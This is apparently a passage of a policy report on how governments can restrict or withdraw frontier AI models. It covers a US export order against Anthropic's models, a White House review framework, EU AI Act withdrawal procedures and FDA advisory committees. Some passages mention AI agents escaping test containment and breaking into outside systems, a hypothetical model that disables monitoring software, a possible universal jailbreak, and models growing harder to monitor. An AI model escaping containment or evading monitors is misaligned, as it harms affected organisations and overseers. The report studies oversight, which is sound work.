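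The harder legal question is what Anthropic exports when a person in Paris asks Fable 5 a question and reads the answer. Rozenshtein and the Harvard essay discuss three possibilities.

| What the order might control | Whom this would affect | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The model's weights | Foreign employees who handle them | Ordinary users never receive the weights, so the order would not affect them |
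| Dangerous answers, such as working attack code | Foreign users who receive such answers | Lutnick restricted the models themselves and did not mention particular answers |
| Any use of the running model | All foreign users | The department has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules |

Only the third theory would support an order as broad as this one. The department's best argument for it concerns distillation, in which a rival asks a model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. Access can transfer some of the technology this way, and Anthropic has often complained that Chinese laboratories do this. The Harvard essay finds the argument weak under the existing rules. The department has said that potential access to a technology does not amount to releasing it. It also exempts object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, from the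 deemed-export rule, although a skilled engineer can reconstruct the original program from it with much work. In January the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members doubted existing law covered it.

Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer that had built its platform on Fable 5, sued the government on 23 June. It argued that the order exceeded the export-control and emergency-powers laws, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). The company dropped the suit once access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, from its lawyers at Spencer Fane. No court therefore decided whether the order was lawful, and the department could send another such letter at any time. An 18-day order may always end before a judge can rule on it, although the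 damage to a business can last much longer.

### Executive Order 14409

On 2 June, ten days before Lutnick's first letter, President Trump took a much gentler approach when he signed Executive Order 14409. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave officials 60 days to set up a classified test of models' cyberattack and cyberdefence abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency, uses the test to decide which models count as "covered frontier models".

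Officials also had to design a voluntary framework with AI developers. A developer can ask whether a model under development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before a limited release to other "trusted partners", and can work with officials to choose those partners. On paper, this gives the government at most advisory power. Trump's order does not require the developer to wait for a favourable result, and it expressly says this section does not authorise "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

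The framework is also narrow because its test measures only cyber abilities. It might not cover a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, or one that hides its actions from its supervisors.

The disclaimer followed a dispute within Trump's coalition. An earlier draft allowed 90 days of government access. The White House cancelled a signing ceremony hours beforehand, reportedly after Sacks and other technology leaders called to object. They argued that the review would slow American companies in their race with China, and some feared that a voluntary review would become a licensing requirement. Twelve days later, Trump signed the version that allowed 30 days.

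Tillipman, who studies government contracting, thinks the review could become mandatory in practice even if everyone respects the disclaimer. The big developers all want to sell to the government, and an agency that buys AI can start by preferring companies that took part in the review, then later refuse to buy from any that did not. She points to FedRAMP, a set of security checks for cloud services that began as guidance to agencies and became a practical condition of selling to them long before Congress wrote it into law. She also objects to the choice of the NSA. CAISI is a civilian office that works under publicly announced agreements, whereas the NSA's director applies a secret threshold, and the order gives companies no right to challenge the result.

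Kessler gave a blunter reason to doubt that the review is voluntary. When asked in July whether the government could make the next laboratory cooperate, he said companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the order's procedure.

### The limited preview of GPT-5.6

On 26 June, the day Lutnick partly lifted the restrictions on Mythos 5, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners and gave officials their names. It had planned to open the model to all its customers but limited the launch at the government's request. McNeal (2026), in *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns*, cites a report that Sam Altman told his staff the government would be "approving access customer by customer". On 8 July the administration cleared a broad launch. The Center for American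 Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* treats that clearance as the point when government approval of releases became regular practice.

The government delayed general access to GPT-5.6 by about twelve days, although it had no legal power to do so. OpenAI was free to refuse the government's request, but Anthropic had reportedly refused a similar one two weeks earlier and lost both its models. Axios reported that OpenAI complained such reviews were not sustainable.

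A staggered launch can be sensible, and Anthropic had restricted Mythos in a similar way in April. But officials announced no finding about GPT-5.6, and neither OpenAI's statement nor Altman's suggests that managers had discounted a warning or changed the safeguards because of the government's intervention. The delay is good evidence that the government can hold up a release, but not that its reviewers improved one.

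### The framework that the White House kept private

Officials finished the voluntary framework by 3 August and presented it the next day to more than a dozen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft. The White House then said it had no plans to publish the framework, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). Trump's order had classified the test and its threshold but not the framework. In Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), a White House official accepted this distinction but said that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

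The framework exempts open models, whose weights anyone can download, according to *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026). The exemption spares smaller developers some work, and open models have usually been less capable than the best closed ones. But review before release matters more for an open model, because nobody can recall it afterwards.

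According to *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026), a report for a Chinese business news service, the White House had also not put one official in charge. The national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, led the work jointly with Bessent and Lutnick. A developer that disagreed with a finding might not know which of the three could change it. Before the August meeting, five Democratic senators had written to ask what criteria officials used to assess models and why they had restricted Anthropic's.

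Tillipman accepts that officials should hide the test questions, since developers could otherwise train their models to pass, but she does not think this justifies hiding what a designation means or how a company can contest one. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, adds the commercial objection that only the big companies have read the rules. Smaller rivals can ask the government about a particular model, but they cannot plan around a document they have not seen.

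In September a coalition of groups from the left and right called for the August framework to be published. On 29 September the White House announced another executive order, on "super intelligence", and an accord with the industry. Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president used the occasion to praise working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Two weeks later the framework was still private, and Conner (2026) listed basic unknowns in *The Many Open Questions*, including which models it covered and whether developers could still share those models with foreign governments. The second question affects the UK's AI Security Institute, which depends on American companies for access to unreleased models.

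### The objection from political misuse

Conner, who also wrote the Center for American Progress article, argues that the administration has created a licensing system without a law. Officials set the standard, choose who gets early access and decide when the public may have a model. He thinks these steps together amount to licensing, though none does alone. Because officials act in private, they could abuse this power unnoticed. He imagines them naming the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election and refusing the Democratic National Committee. They could also hold back one company's model while letting a competitor in which the president's family had invested release its own, or demand changes to a model's political content as a condition of release.

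The objection is strong because this administration was already in a bitter dispute with Anthropic, which had wanted to keep its models out of autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. A Pentagon official called Dario Amodei "a liar" with "a god-complex". In February Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the Pentagon later designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that threaten national security.

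Courts have since disagreed about the Pentagon's measures. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that the Pentagon had illegally punished Anthropic for its criticism, according to NPR's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*. She wrote of the government's evidence that "the record is slim" in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). On 25 September a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a different law. That decision still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. Neither court ruled on the export order.

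Some evidence suggests that the 12 June order was another act of retaliation. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated it as proof that the Pentagon had been right to throw Anthropic out. Rozenshtein cites reports that the government had no plans to control other models with comparable cyber abilities.

Several facts make it less likely that officials were pursuing a vendetta against Anthropic. The complaint came from Amazon, which has invested heavily in Anthropic and so had good reason not to damage it. Within two weeks officials had also restricted OpenAI, which was on much better terms with them, and they lifted the controls on Anthropic's models after a technical repair. Anthropic had also spent months warning publicly that Mythos was dangerous, and one security researcher said that a company that keeps describing its product as a munition should expect a government to believe it.

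The charge of retaliation is therefore unproved, but the objection does not depend on it. Lutnick gave no reasons, applied no published standard and faced no review by other departments, so outsiders could not have told an honest decision from a vindictive one. Executives who watched this may hesitate to criticise officials who can halt their best product, even if those officials always act in good faith.

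### The case for an emergency power

Many critics of the June order still want the government to be able to stop a model. Amodei had called for such a power two days before the letter arrived. Anthropic repeated its support on the night of the shutdown, but said the process should be "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The Center for American Progress accepts that a different administration might legitimately have restricted Mythos.

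The case for an emergency government power rests mainly on speed. If Amazon had found a universal jailbreak, anyone with a Fable 5 account could have used the full hacking ability of Mythos, and more systems might have been damaged each day. Anthropic's trust would have been too slow, and the government testers could only have given advice. The company's managers might have acted within hours, but a government needs the power for when managers wrongly decide that a warning can wait. Officials may also know from intelligence work that someone is already exploiting a flaw, and be unable to tell the company how they know.

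Supporters of such a power disagree with the Commerce Department mainly over what should happen after the first few hours. Rasser argues that even if the government's technical case was sound, the government should have used a structured process instead of relying on one company's word about another. He wants Congress to create a review agency with a range of remedies short of a shutdown. The Center for American Progress would let the executive branch restrict a model temporarily, as long as it disclosed the restriction and a court could review it.

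Time limits would make a mistake easier to correct. If Lutnick's order had expired after seven days unless a judge renewed it, he would have had to produce his evidence by 19 June, and Anthropic could have answered with its tests of weaker models. Fable 5 might have returned about eleven days sooner, or the public might have learned what the government feared. Time limits would not prevent every abuse, because a president could still take a rival's model offline for the last week of an election campaign.

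## The European AI Office and its scientific panel

Among the AI cases in this report, only the European Union has a standing law under which a regulator can restrict or withdraw a general-purpose AI model. Under this law, the AI Act adopted in 2024, the European Commission, the EU's executive, supervises these models through its AI Office. Developers' duties under this part of the Act began in August 2025, and the Commission could enforce them from 2 August 2026.

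The strictest duties cover models with "systemic risk". The law presumes that a model poses such risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), an overview from the Future of Life Institute. The European Commission explains that developers must notify it when they know they are building such a model, and must assess and reduce the risks. They do not need its permission to release the model, so the Commission's main power is to recall models after release.

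The AI Office can still influence a model before release. Since 2025 it has held "technical compliance dialogues" with developers about how they handle risk. The Commission calls these talks a "first tool of choice" and keeps its formal powers for cases they do not resolve. The office's power before a launch is advisory, but a developer that ignores its advice risks enforcement later.

### From an alert to a withdrawal

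The formal route can begin with the scientific panel, which has up to 60 outside experts. Under Article 90 of the Act, the panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level. The alert must describe the facts and give reasons. The Commission can then choose to use its powers after informing the AI Board, which represents the member states. It can also act without an alert.

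Under Article 91, the Commission can first ask developers for the records they have to keep and any other information it needs to check whether they are obeying the Act. Each request sets its own deadline.

If the documents don't settle the matter, or the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk, the AI Office can evaluate the model under *Article 92* after consulting the Board. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), its procedural rules from July, the Commission can demand the model's weights, its source code and every level of access that the developer's own employees have. It can also make the developer turn off any logging that would show what the evaluators are doing. In September, Anthropic and OpenAI promised outside evaluators employee-level access, but they could withdraw that promise, whereas a company that refuses the Commission faces a fine.

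The Commission may appoint outside experts to run the evaluation. When it judges their independence, it must consider any contracts they have had with the developer or other developers over at least the previous 12 months. This precaution is sensible, but it counts against the most experienced evaluators, such as METR and Apollo Research, which have both spent 2026 testing models for the companies the Commission might investigate.

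Under Article 93, the Commission can then ask a developer to comply with certain duties, reduce a risk that an evaluation has substantiated, or "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model". If the developer offers commitments instead, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter.

A developer that refuses a request can be fined under Article 101 up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. If it expected to earn more than this from the model in Europe, it might be tempted to refuse and pay the fine.

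The Act gives developers the procedural rights in an existing EU law on product safety, including at least ten working days to respond before an authority imposes a measure, unless the matter is too urgent (Springlex, 2024). Before fining a developer, the Commission must share its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. The developer can then go to the Court of Justice of the European Union, which can review every Commission decision under the Act, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 169*. The court can cancel, reduce or increase a fine. Suing does not automatically suspend a decision, so a developer that wanted to keep its model on sale during the case would have to ask the court for a suspension.

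### What the panel can and cannot compel

The panel's members can vote for an alert, but they cannot compel anyone to act on it. The AI Office decides whether to act, and must do so within two weeks under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), which governs the panel. If the office decides not to act, it closes the alert, and the panel has no right of appeal. The office can also ask the panel for more information, and the alert is not considered complete until the panel supplies it. The office could use such requests to delay a decision.

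An alert needs the support of a majority of all members, currently 31 of 60. This protects developers from alerts backed by only one or two experts. It also means that a majority must be persuaded about a model most members have probably never tested, perhaps within days of its launch.

It is hard for a member of the scientific panel to get the evidence needed to persuade colleagues to support an alert. The panel cannot question a developer directly. A third of its members must agree before the rapporteur, the member in charge of a task, can request confidential documents. The AI Office then has two weeks to decide whether the request is necessary and proportionate, and it may refuse. If it agrees and the Commission obtains the documents, only the rapporteur and two assisting members may read them. The other members would have to rely partly on those three people's account when voting on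 an alert.

The Commission chose the panel's members from applicants to a public call and appointed them in June 2026. Each EU country has one to three members if enough qualified people apply, and at least four-fifths of the panel must be citizens of the EU or its closest partner states. The Commission says most members work in universities. They include Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning. The members nominated Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher on AI risk, for chair.

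Members may not work for an AI developer, or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. They publish declarations of interest, and the Commission considers conflicts when it assigns tasks. Some cases will need judgement. Marius Hobbhahn, for example, co-founded Apollo Research, which tested GPT-6 Astra for OpenAI before its release. Excluding everyone with such ties would leave the panel short of people who know how to test frontier models.

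The panel is less independent of the Commission, which appoints members for two years and decides whether to renew their terms. The Commission pays them only for tasks the AI Office requests, so members who prepare an alert on their own initiative seem to do so unpaid. Most have other jobs, which reduces the Commission's financial leverage over them but also limits the time they can spend on such alerts.

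### An alert one week after launch

Suppose a developer releases a model on Monday 1 February 2027. A week later, the panel issues an alert because its members have found that the model can disable the monitoring software on a customer's computers. The table shows the full process, with dates that assume the Commission moves quickly and the developer cooperates.

| Step | Who decides | Legal time limit | Example date |
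|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | A majority of the panel | None | 8 February |
| Decision to act or close the alert | AI Office | Two weeks from a complete alert | 22 February |
| Developer supplies documents | Commission sets the deadline | No fixed period; ten days assumed | 4 March |
| Consultation of the Board, then access to the model | AI Office and Commission | Commission sets the deadline for access; one week assumed | 11 March |
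| Evaluation | AI Office or its experts | None; three weeks assumed | 1 April |
| Developer responds to the proposed withdrawal | Commission sets the deadline | At least ten working days, unless urgent | 15 April |
| Withdrawal | Commission requests it | None; next day assumed | 16 April |

By mid-April, Europeans would have used the model for 74 days, and the developer might be about to replace it anyway. OpenAI, for example, released GPT-6.2 Astra 75 days after GPT-6 Astra. If the developer refused to withdraw the model, the Commission would have to begin fine proceedings. The developer would then have at least 21 more days to reply, and the Commission would have no deadline for its final decision.

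The Commission could lawfully go faster. The AI Office could accept the alert on the day it arrived. Article 93 requires an evaluation before the Commission asks for measures to reduce a systemic risk, but not before it asks a provider to withdraw a model. Skipping the evaluation would still be risky, because the Commission might have to defend its decision in court without having tested the model.

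The July rules also let the Commission order interim measures before it opens fine proceedings, if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. These measures include "preventing a general-purpose AI model from being made available on the market". In the example, such an order might arrive within days of the alert. The Commission needs only preliminary evidence that the developer has broken the Act, but evidence of danger alone is not enough. However, a developer that had overlooked the danger might well have failed in its duty to assess and reduce risks.

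Read literally, this wording could also cover a model that has not yet launched, which would give the Commission something close to a veto. This would still differ from an approval system, because a launch would go ahead unless the Commission learned of a problem in time and objected. The rule's legal basis is also uncertain. The Commission made the July rules under two provisions of the Act that call for detailed arrangements for evaluations and for fine proceedings. A developer could argue that a power to ban a model goes well beyond this. The Commission could reply that Article 93 already lets it restrict a model, and that the rule only sets out a procedure for emergencies. The Commission has not publicly used the rule, so no court has had to settle the question.

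A withdrawal would also apply only to the European market. It would protect European customers from a model that damages their own systems, but not from an attacker elsewhere who uses the same model against them.

The European procedure is slow, but it gives a developer more protection than Anthropic had when the US government forced it to shut down Fable 5. The Commission must act on published grounds and, except in an emergency, must hear the developer first.

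### The inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

The Commission first used its new powers in August, when it asked leading developers for information on cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. A few weeks earlier, OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, and Anthropic disclosed that one of its models had gained access to three outside organisations during tests.

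Both companies gave the AI Office documents voluntarily. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported in October that the office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of technology, said that in its first requests the Commission had asked, among other things, whether developers ran models in environments the models could not escape. She also considered the existing rules adequate for dealing with rogue agents, according to *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (The News International, 2026).

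After a special meeting with Virkkunen on 9 October, panel members contributed questions to the requests for OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The companies had to report every case in which a model had breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what they had since changed. The Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. The panel's role here is modest but useful, because specialists can spot what a company's first answer leaves out and did not need 31 votes to suggest a question.

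The Commission has not announced any alert from the panel, and its account of the panel's November meeting mentions none. The panel may still have issued one, since the rules require publication of its opinions and recommendations but do not mention alerts. An alert about these incidents would have added little, because the AI Office was already investigating them.

On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. A spokesperson replied that the Commission had so far "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the answers (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Four months after gaining its powers, the Commission had therefore not announced an evaluation, a restriction or a fine. Meanwhile, OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra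 and GPT-6.2 Astra. The requests may have led the companies to improve their test environments, but there is no public sign that the requests changed a release.

Three European policy groups think the Commission should go further. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, they and co-signatories including the computer scientist Stuart Russell called for the full range of steps, from evaluations to removal from the market. They also want the EU to be able to verify developers' statements, such as reported test results, because the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations. The second demand seems more urgent, because the Commission can already order a company to give access to its model, but that achieves little without enough skilled people to examine it.

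### The dispute over the research exemption

The companies may argue that the Act does not cover the incidents, because both companies' agents escaped during tests. The Act, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, exempts "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before it goes on the market or into service. In October, lawyers questioned whether the AI Office had authority over the incidents.

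The exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", which appears to mean trials that a company deliberately runs outside the laboratory. The agents attacked real systems, but OpenAI and Anthropic had meant to keep them inside the laboratory, so the Commission would have to interpret the phrase more broadly to include an accident.

Apollo Research argues more convincingly that the Act begins to apply when a developer deploys an AI system internally, even if no customer ever uses it. Experiments and training before that point stay exempt. On this reading, an agent that already writes a company's everyday code would be covered, while a new model in a security test probably would not.

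The Commission could also focus on models that the companies later sold. People familiar with its plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. An explanatory passage in the Act, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, supports the exemption for product research but preserves developers' duties once the resulting system goes on the market. OpenAI therefore had to assess GPT-6 Astra's risks properly before releasing it in September, and the Hugging Face breach was obvious evidence to consider. The Commission could ask whether OpenAI had done so without claiming authority over the test itself.

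This is probably the Commission's safest course, but it would not help with a model that a developer tests and never releases. Such a model can still escape the developer's control and break into a hospital's computers. If the companies' reading of the exemption is right, the Commission could do little about the model under the AI Act, and Europeans would have to rely on other laws and the developer's own precautions.

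## Advisory committees at the US Food and Drug Administration

A company must get approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the federal agency that regulates medicines, before it can sell a new drug in the United States. No law in the United States or the European Union requires AI developers to get this kind of approval before releasing a model. When a decision is difficult, the FDA can ask a committee of outside experts to discuss the evidence in public and vote. The vote is advisory, and the FDA makes the final decision on whether the drug can be sold.

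A company must give the FDA evidence that its drug is safe and "substantial evidence" that it works, which normally means controlled trials. The FDA does not have to prove that the drug is dangerous. If the agency is not satisfied, it sends a "complete response letter" that lists what is missing. The company can then do more work and apply again, so a refusal often only delays approval.

A company can challenge a refusal in court. The health secretary, who is the FDA commissioner's superior, can also overrule the commissioner. Kathleen Sebelius did so in 2011, when the commissioner was ready to let girls of any age buy a morning-after pill without a prescription.

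### How a committee reaches its vote

The committees took their current form under a 1972 law on the government's use of outside experts. Each covers a field, such as cancer or the nervous system. The FDA chooses the members, who are mostly doctors and scientists but also include people who represent patients or consumers. Drug committees also have an industry representative, who joins the discussion but does not vote.

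The agency can add temporary voting members for a particular drug, and their votes can decide the outcome. *Temporary FDA Advisory Committee Members, Recommendations, and Agency Actions, 2017-2021* counts these votes alongside those of standing members. A former FDA official told BioSpace, a trade publication, that the committee on cell and gene therapies had only four standing members in July 2026. Thirteen people voted at its meeting on a melanoma drug that month, so most of them were probably temporary.

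Before each meeting, members report investments, grants and contracts that the decision could affect. The FDA excludes people with serious conflicts, but when it needs someone's expertise it can grant a waiver, which it publishes.

FDA staff first review the company's application and identify the questions they want advice on. The staff and the company then each brief the members in writing. For one meeting described below, *Briefing Memorandum to the Committee* (Dunn, Bastings and colleagues, 2016) set out the staff's view 16 days in advance. At the meeting, the company and the staff present their cases, members of the public speak, and the committee questions both sides. Members vote simultaneously so that nobody can follow an early voter, then explain their votes one by one.

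Unlike OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, an FDA advisory committee hears from both the maker and government scientists who have reanalysed the maker's data and may disagree with the maker in front of its members.

The FDA writes the question that the committee votes on. Asking whether a drug's benefits outweigh its risks may produce a different vote from asking whether approval should wait for another trial. A yes-or-no vote can also hide a lot of doubt. *Difficulty With Binary Voting Among FDA Oncology Advisory Committee Members* searched the cancer committee's transcripts from 2008 to 2022 for members who said they had struggled to choose.

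### How often the agency departs from the vote

Two studies have compared committee votes with what the FDA did afterwards. *Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions* (Zhang et al., 2019) examined 376 meetings on medical products, including devices. According to RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals, 271 of these meetings concerned first approvals, 78 concerned new uses of an approved product and 27 concerned safety measures. *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* (Daval, Teng et al., 2023) covered 409 meetings, all on drugs, and could compare 298 votes with an FDA decision.

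| | Zhang and colleagues | Daval and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Meetings held | 2008 to 2015 | 2010 to 2021 |
| Agency departed from the vote | 22% | 12% |
| Departures after a favourable vote | 23% | New drugs: 15% after one year, 3% by November 2022 |
| Departures after an unfavourable vote | 19% | New drugs: 12% after one year, 33% by November 2022 |

Findings seem to conflict on whether the FDA tends to be stricter or more lenient than its advisory committees when the two disagree. Zhang and colleagues found that the agency was stricter in three-quarters of disagreements, but Daval and colleagues found that the committee was stricter more often.

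Most of this conflict arises because committees vote in favour much more often than against, which gives the FDA more favourable votes to depart from. In the earlier study, the FDA departed from favourable and unfavourable votes at similar rates, 23% and 19% respectively (MedCity News, 2019). Combined with the totals, these rates imply roughly 270 favourable votes and 110 unfavourable ones.

Timing explains the rest. Daval and colleagues note that the earlier study followed each product for only a year. When they applied the same limit to new drugs, they too found similar rates in both directions. Over a longer period, the FDA approved nearly all the drugs that committees had supported and a third of those they had opposed. Among approved drugs, the median wait was 74 days after a favourable vote and 700 days after an unfavourable one.

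The company may have produced better evidence before many of those late approvals, so they were not clear overrides of the committee. The FDA approved only eight of 66 drugs within a year of an unfavourable vote. It seldom took new evidence back to the committee, but in the eight cases where a committee voted on a drug a second time, it voted in favour and the FDA approved the drug.

High agreement between committees and the FDA also does not prove that committees have much influence. Daval and colleagues offer three explanations: the experts may persuade the agency, they may predict what it was already going to do, or the agency may arrange the meeting to get the answer it wants. To tell these apart, a researcher would need to know what FDA officials intended before each vote. Without that information, neither study can show how often a committee led the agency to heed a warning that had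 been discounted.

The safety votes are the most relevant to the question because they concern whether to restrict or withdraw a drug already on sale. The FDA followed 23 of 26 such votes in the later study. In the other three cases, it declined to take a precaution the committee wanted, such as changing the dosage instructions for acetaminophen, a common painkiller.

A committee also cannot make the FDA consult it on a case. The FDA kept following most of the advice it received, but the number of drug committee meetings fell from 50 in 2012 to 18 in 2021. An earlier study that Daval and colleagues cite found that committees had reviewed more than half of the new drugs approved in 2010, but only 6% of those approved in 2021.

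### Eteplirsen

Duchenne muscular dystrophy is a genetic disease that mainly affects boys. Their muscles make almost no dystrophin, a protein, so they usually lose the ability to walk before adulthood and die young. Sarepta's drug eteplirsen is meant to make muscle cells skip a faulty stretch of genetic instructions and produce a shorter, partly working form of dystrophin. It is suitable for about 13% of patients.

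Sarepta's main study had 12 boys. For the first 24 weeks, eight received the drug at one of two doses and four received a placebo. All 12 then received the drug. The company reported that two treated boys had lost the ability to walk after four years, compared with 10 of 13 untreated boys in historical records. The untreated boys were not part of the trial and may have differed in their care or the severity of their disease. FDA staff had urged Sarepta to run a randomised trial with a placebo group.

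Sarepta could also seek accelerated approval. For a serious disease, the FDA can approve a drug because of its effect on a surrogate endpoint, a laboratory measurement that is "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit to patients. The company must then confirm the benefit in a further trial. Sarepta's surrogate was the protein dystrophin. After 180 weeks, treated boys had on average 0.93% of the normal amount, according to Borio (2016), in *Scientific Dispute Resolution Appeal regarding Eteplirsen*. Sarepta preferred to measure the share of muscle fibres containing any dystrophin, however little, which rose from 1.1% to 17.4%.

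The committee met on 25 April 2016 in front of hundreds of patients and supporters. Nearly all of the 52 public speakers wanted the drug approved. Members voted 7–3 against ordinary approval, with three abstentions, and 7–6 against accelerated approval, as Brennan (2016) reported in *FDA Panel Votes Against Approval for Sarepta DMD Drug*. Janet Woodcock, who ran the FDA's drug centre, told the meeting that failing to approve a drug that worked could have terrible consequences for patients.

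After the meeting, the FDA asked Sarepta to measure dystrophin in 13 boys from another study, and agency staff watched the laboratory work. Dystrophin rose by only about 0.2% to 0.3% of the normal level. Woodcock decided this was enough for accelerated approval. Ellis Unger, a senior official under her, thought patients would need about 10% to benefit, and he formally appealed her decision. He pointed out that the agency's neurology, statistics and pharmacology reviewers all agreed that Sarepta had not shown the drug to be effective, RAPS reported.

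Unger's appeal went to an internal board, which could examine only whether the process had been fair. The board found the process fair but encouraged the commissioner, Robert Califf, to review the science himself or convene experts to do so. Califf deferred to Woodcock. According to Pink Sheet's *Exondys Approval*, he said he had no technical expertise beyond that of the people already involved. Pink Sheet later reported that he also did not want a political appointee to interfere in a drug approval. The FDA approved eteplirsen on 19 September 2016.

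One official had therefore gone against the advice of both the outside committee and most of the agency's own specialists. According to BioPharma Dive, some staff thought she had also discouraged debate by getting involved early, including in six to 12 meetings with patient groups. Her position was still defensible because the disease is fatal, no other treatment existed, and neither side had found serious safety problems. In a statement carried by Fortune (2016), she said that drugs for rare diseases are especially hard to study because so few patients have them.

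The argument for approving a drug first and confirming its benefit later depends on the confirmatory trial being completed. Results from Sarepta's trial were due by 2021, but the trial was still running in 2023. European regulators refused to approve the drug in 2018, while American doctors continued to prescribe it. Seven years after the US approval, no controlled trial had settled the doubt that divided the committee.

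Outsiders can see who disagreed about the override and why, because the FDA released Unger's appeal, Woodcock's reasoning and the board's findings. No AI developer has published a comparable record of a disputed release.

### Aducanumab

Biogen's drug aducanumab removes deposits of a protein called amyloid from the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease. The company stopped two large trials in March 2019 after an interim analysis predicted that both would fail. With more data, Biogen later found that patients on the high dose in one trial had declined about 22% more slowly than those on placebo. The other trial still showed no benefit.

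Senior FDA officials were enthusiastic about the positive trial, and the agency and Biogen wrote a joint briefing document for the committee. An FDA statistician dissented. On 6 November 2020 the agency asked members whether the positive trial could serve as the main evidence that the drug worked, given everything else they had seen. Ten members said no, one was uncertain and nobody said yes.

The FDA granted aducanumab accelerated approval on 7 June 2021 because the drug removed amyloid, which the agency judged reasonably likely to slow the disease. At the November meeting, officials had told committee members that they were not using amyloid in this way. The FDA thus overrode the committee's vote using an argument it had never asked the committee to assess.

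Joel Perlmutter, David Knopman and Aaron Kesselheim resigned from the committee. Kesselheim, a Harvard professor, had also sat on the eteplirsen committee and later co-wrote the study by Daval and colleagues. The resignations attracted attention but could not affect the approval.

Aducanumab failed commercially. Scans showed brain swelling or small bleeds in about 40% of trial patients on the high dose, and Biogen initially charged $56,000 a year. In 2022 Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, limited coverage mainly to patients in clinical trials, which removed most of the market. Biogen announced in January 2024 that it would abandon the drug and end the confirmatory trial, saying it wanted to spend the money on other treatments and had no new concerns about safety or effectiveness.

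Medicare did what the committee could not, based on its own assessment. But the public vote and the resignations had already shown doctors and officials how weak many specialists thought the evidence was, which they could not have learned from a confidential committee.

The FDA's view of amyloid was plausible. Lecanemab, a related drug, later slowed decline modestly in a large trial, and the FDA gave it full approval in 2023 after a committee supported it unanimously. That trial strengthens the case for amyloid as a surrogate but does not show that aducanumab helped patients.

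### Frances Kelsey and thalidomide

The FDA's most famous refusal to approve a drug did not involve an advisory committee. In September 1960, the William S. Merrell Company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. The FDA assigned the application to Frances Kelsey, a doctor and pharmacologist who had joined the agency a month earlier.

Under the law of the time, the company had to submit evidence that thalidomide was safe, but its application would take effect automatically after 60 days unless the FDA objected. Kelsey and her colleagues found the safety evidence thin. In November, shortly before the deadline, she wrote to the company that its application was incomplete. The 60-day period did not begin until an application was complete, so the company had to send more data and wait another 60 days. Kelsey did the same again when the new data did not satisfy her.

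Merrell contacted her or her superiors about 50 times, but her superiors supported her. In February 1961 she read a letter in the *British Medical Journal* from a doctor whose patients had developed nerve damage after taking thalidomide for a long time. She asked the company to investigate, and later to show that the drug was safe in pregnancy, since a drug that damaged adults' nerves might also harm a fetus.

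In November 1961 the German doctor Widukind Lenz linked thalidomide to severe birth defects, and the drug's German maker withdrew it. Merrell dropped its American application the following March. The drug caused birth defects in more than 10,000 children worldwide. The FDA found 17 of them in the United States, including some whose mothers had taken the drug abroad. Merrell had given about 2.5 million tablets to more than 1,000 American doctors for supposed trials, which Kelsey had no power to stop.

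Kelsey did not know about the birth defects when she first objected. She had a file that failed to show the drug was safe and, later, a warning about nerve damage that Merrell played down. Because the company had to supply evidence of safety, these were enough to keep the drug out before anyone had found the much worse danger. The European Commission, by contrast, usually has to find evidence against an AI model that is already on sale.

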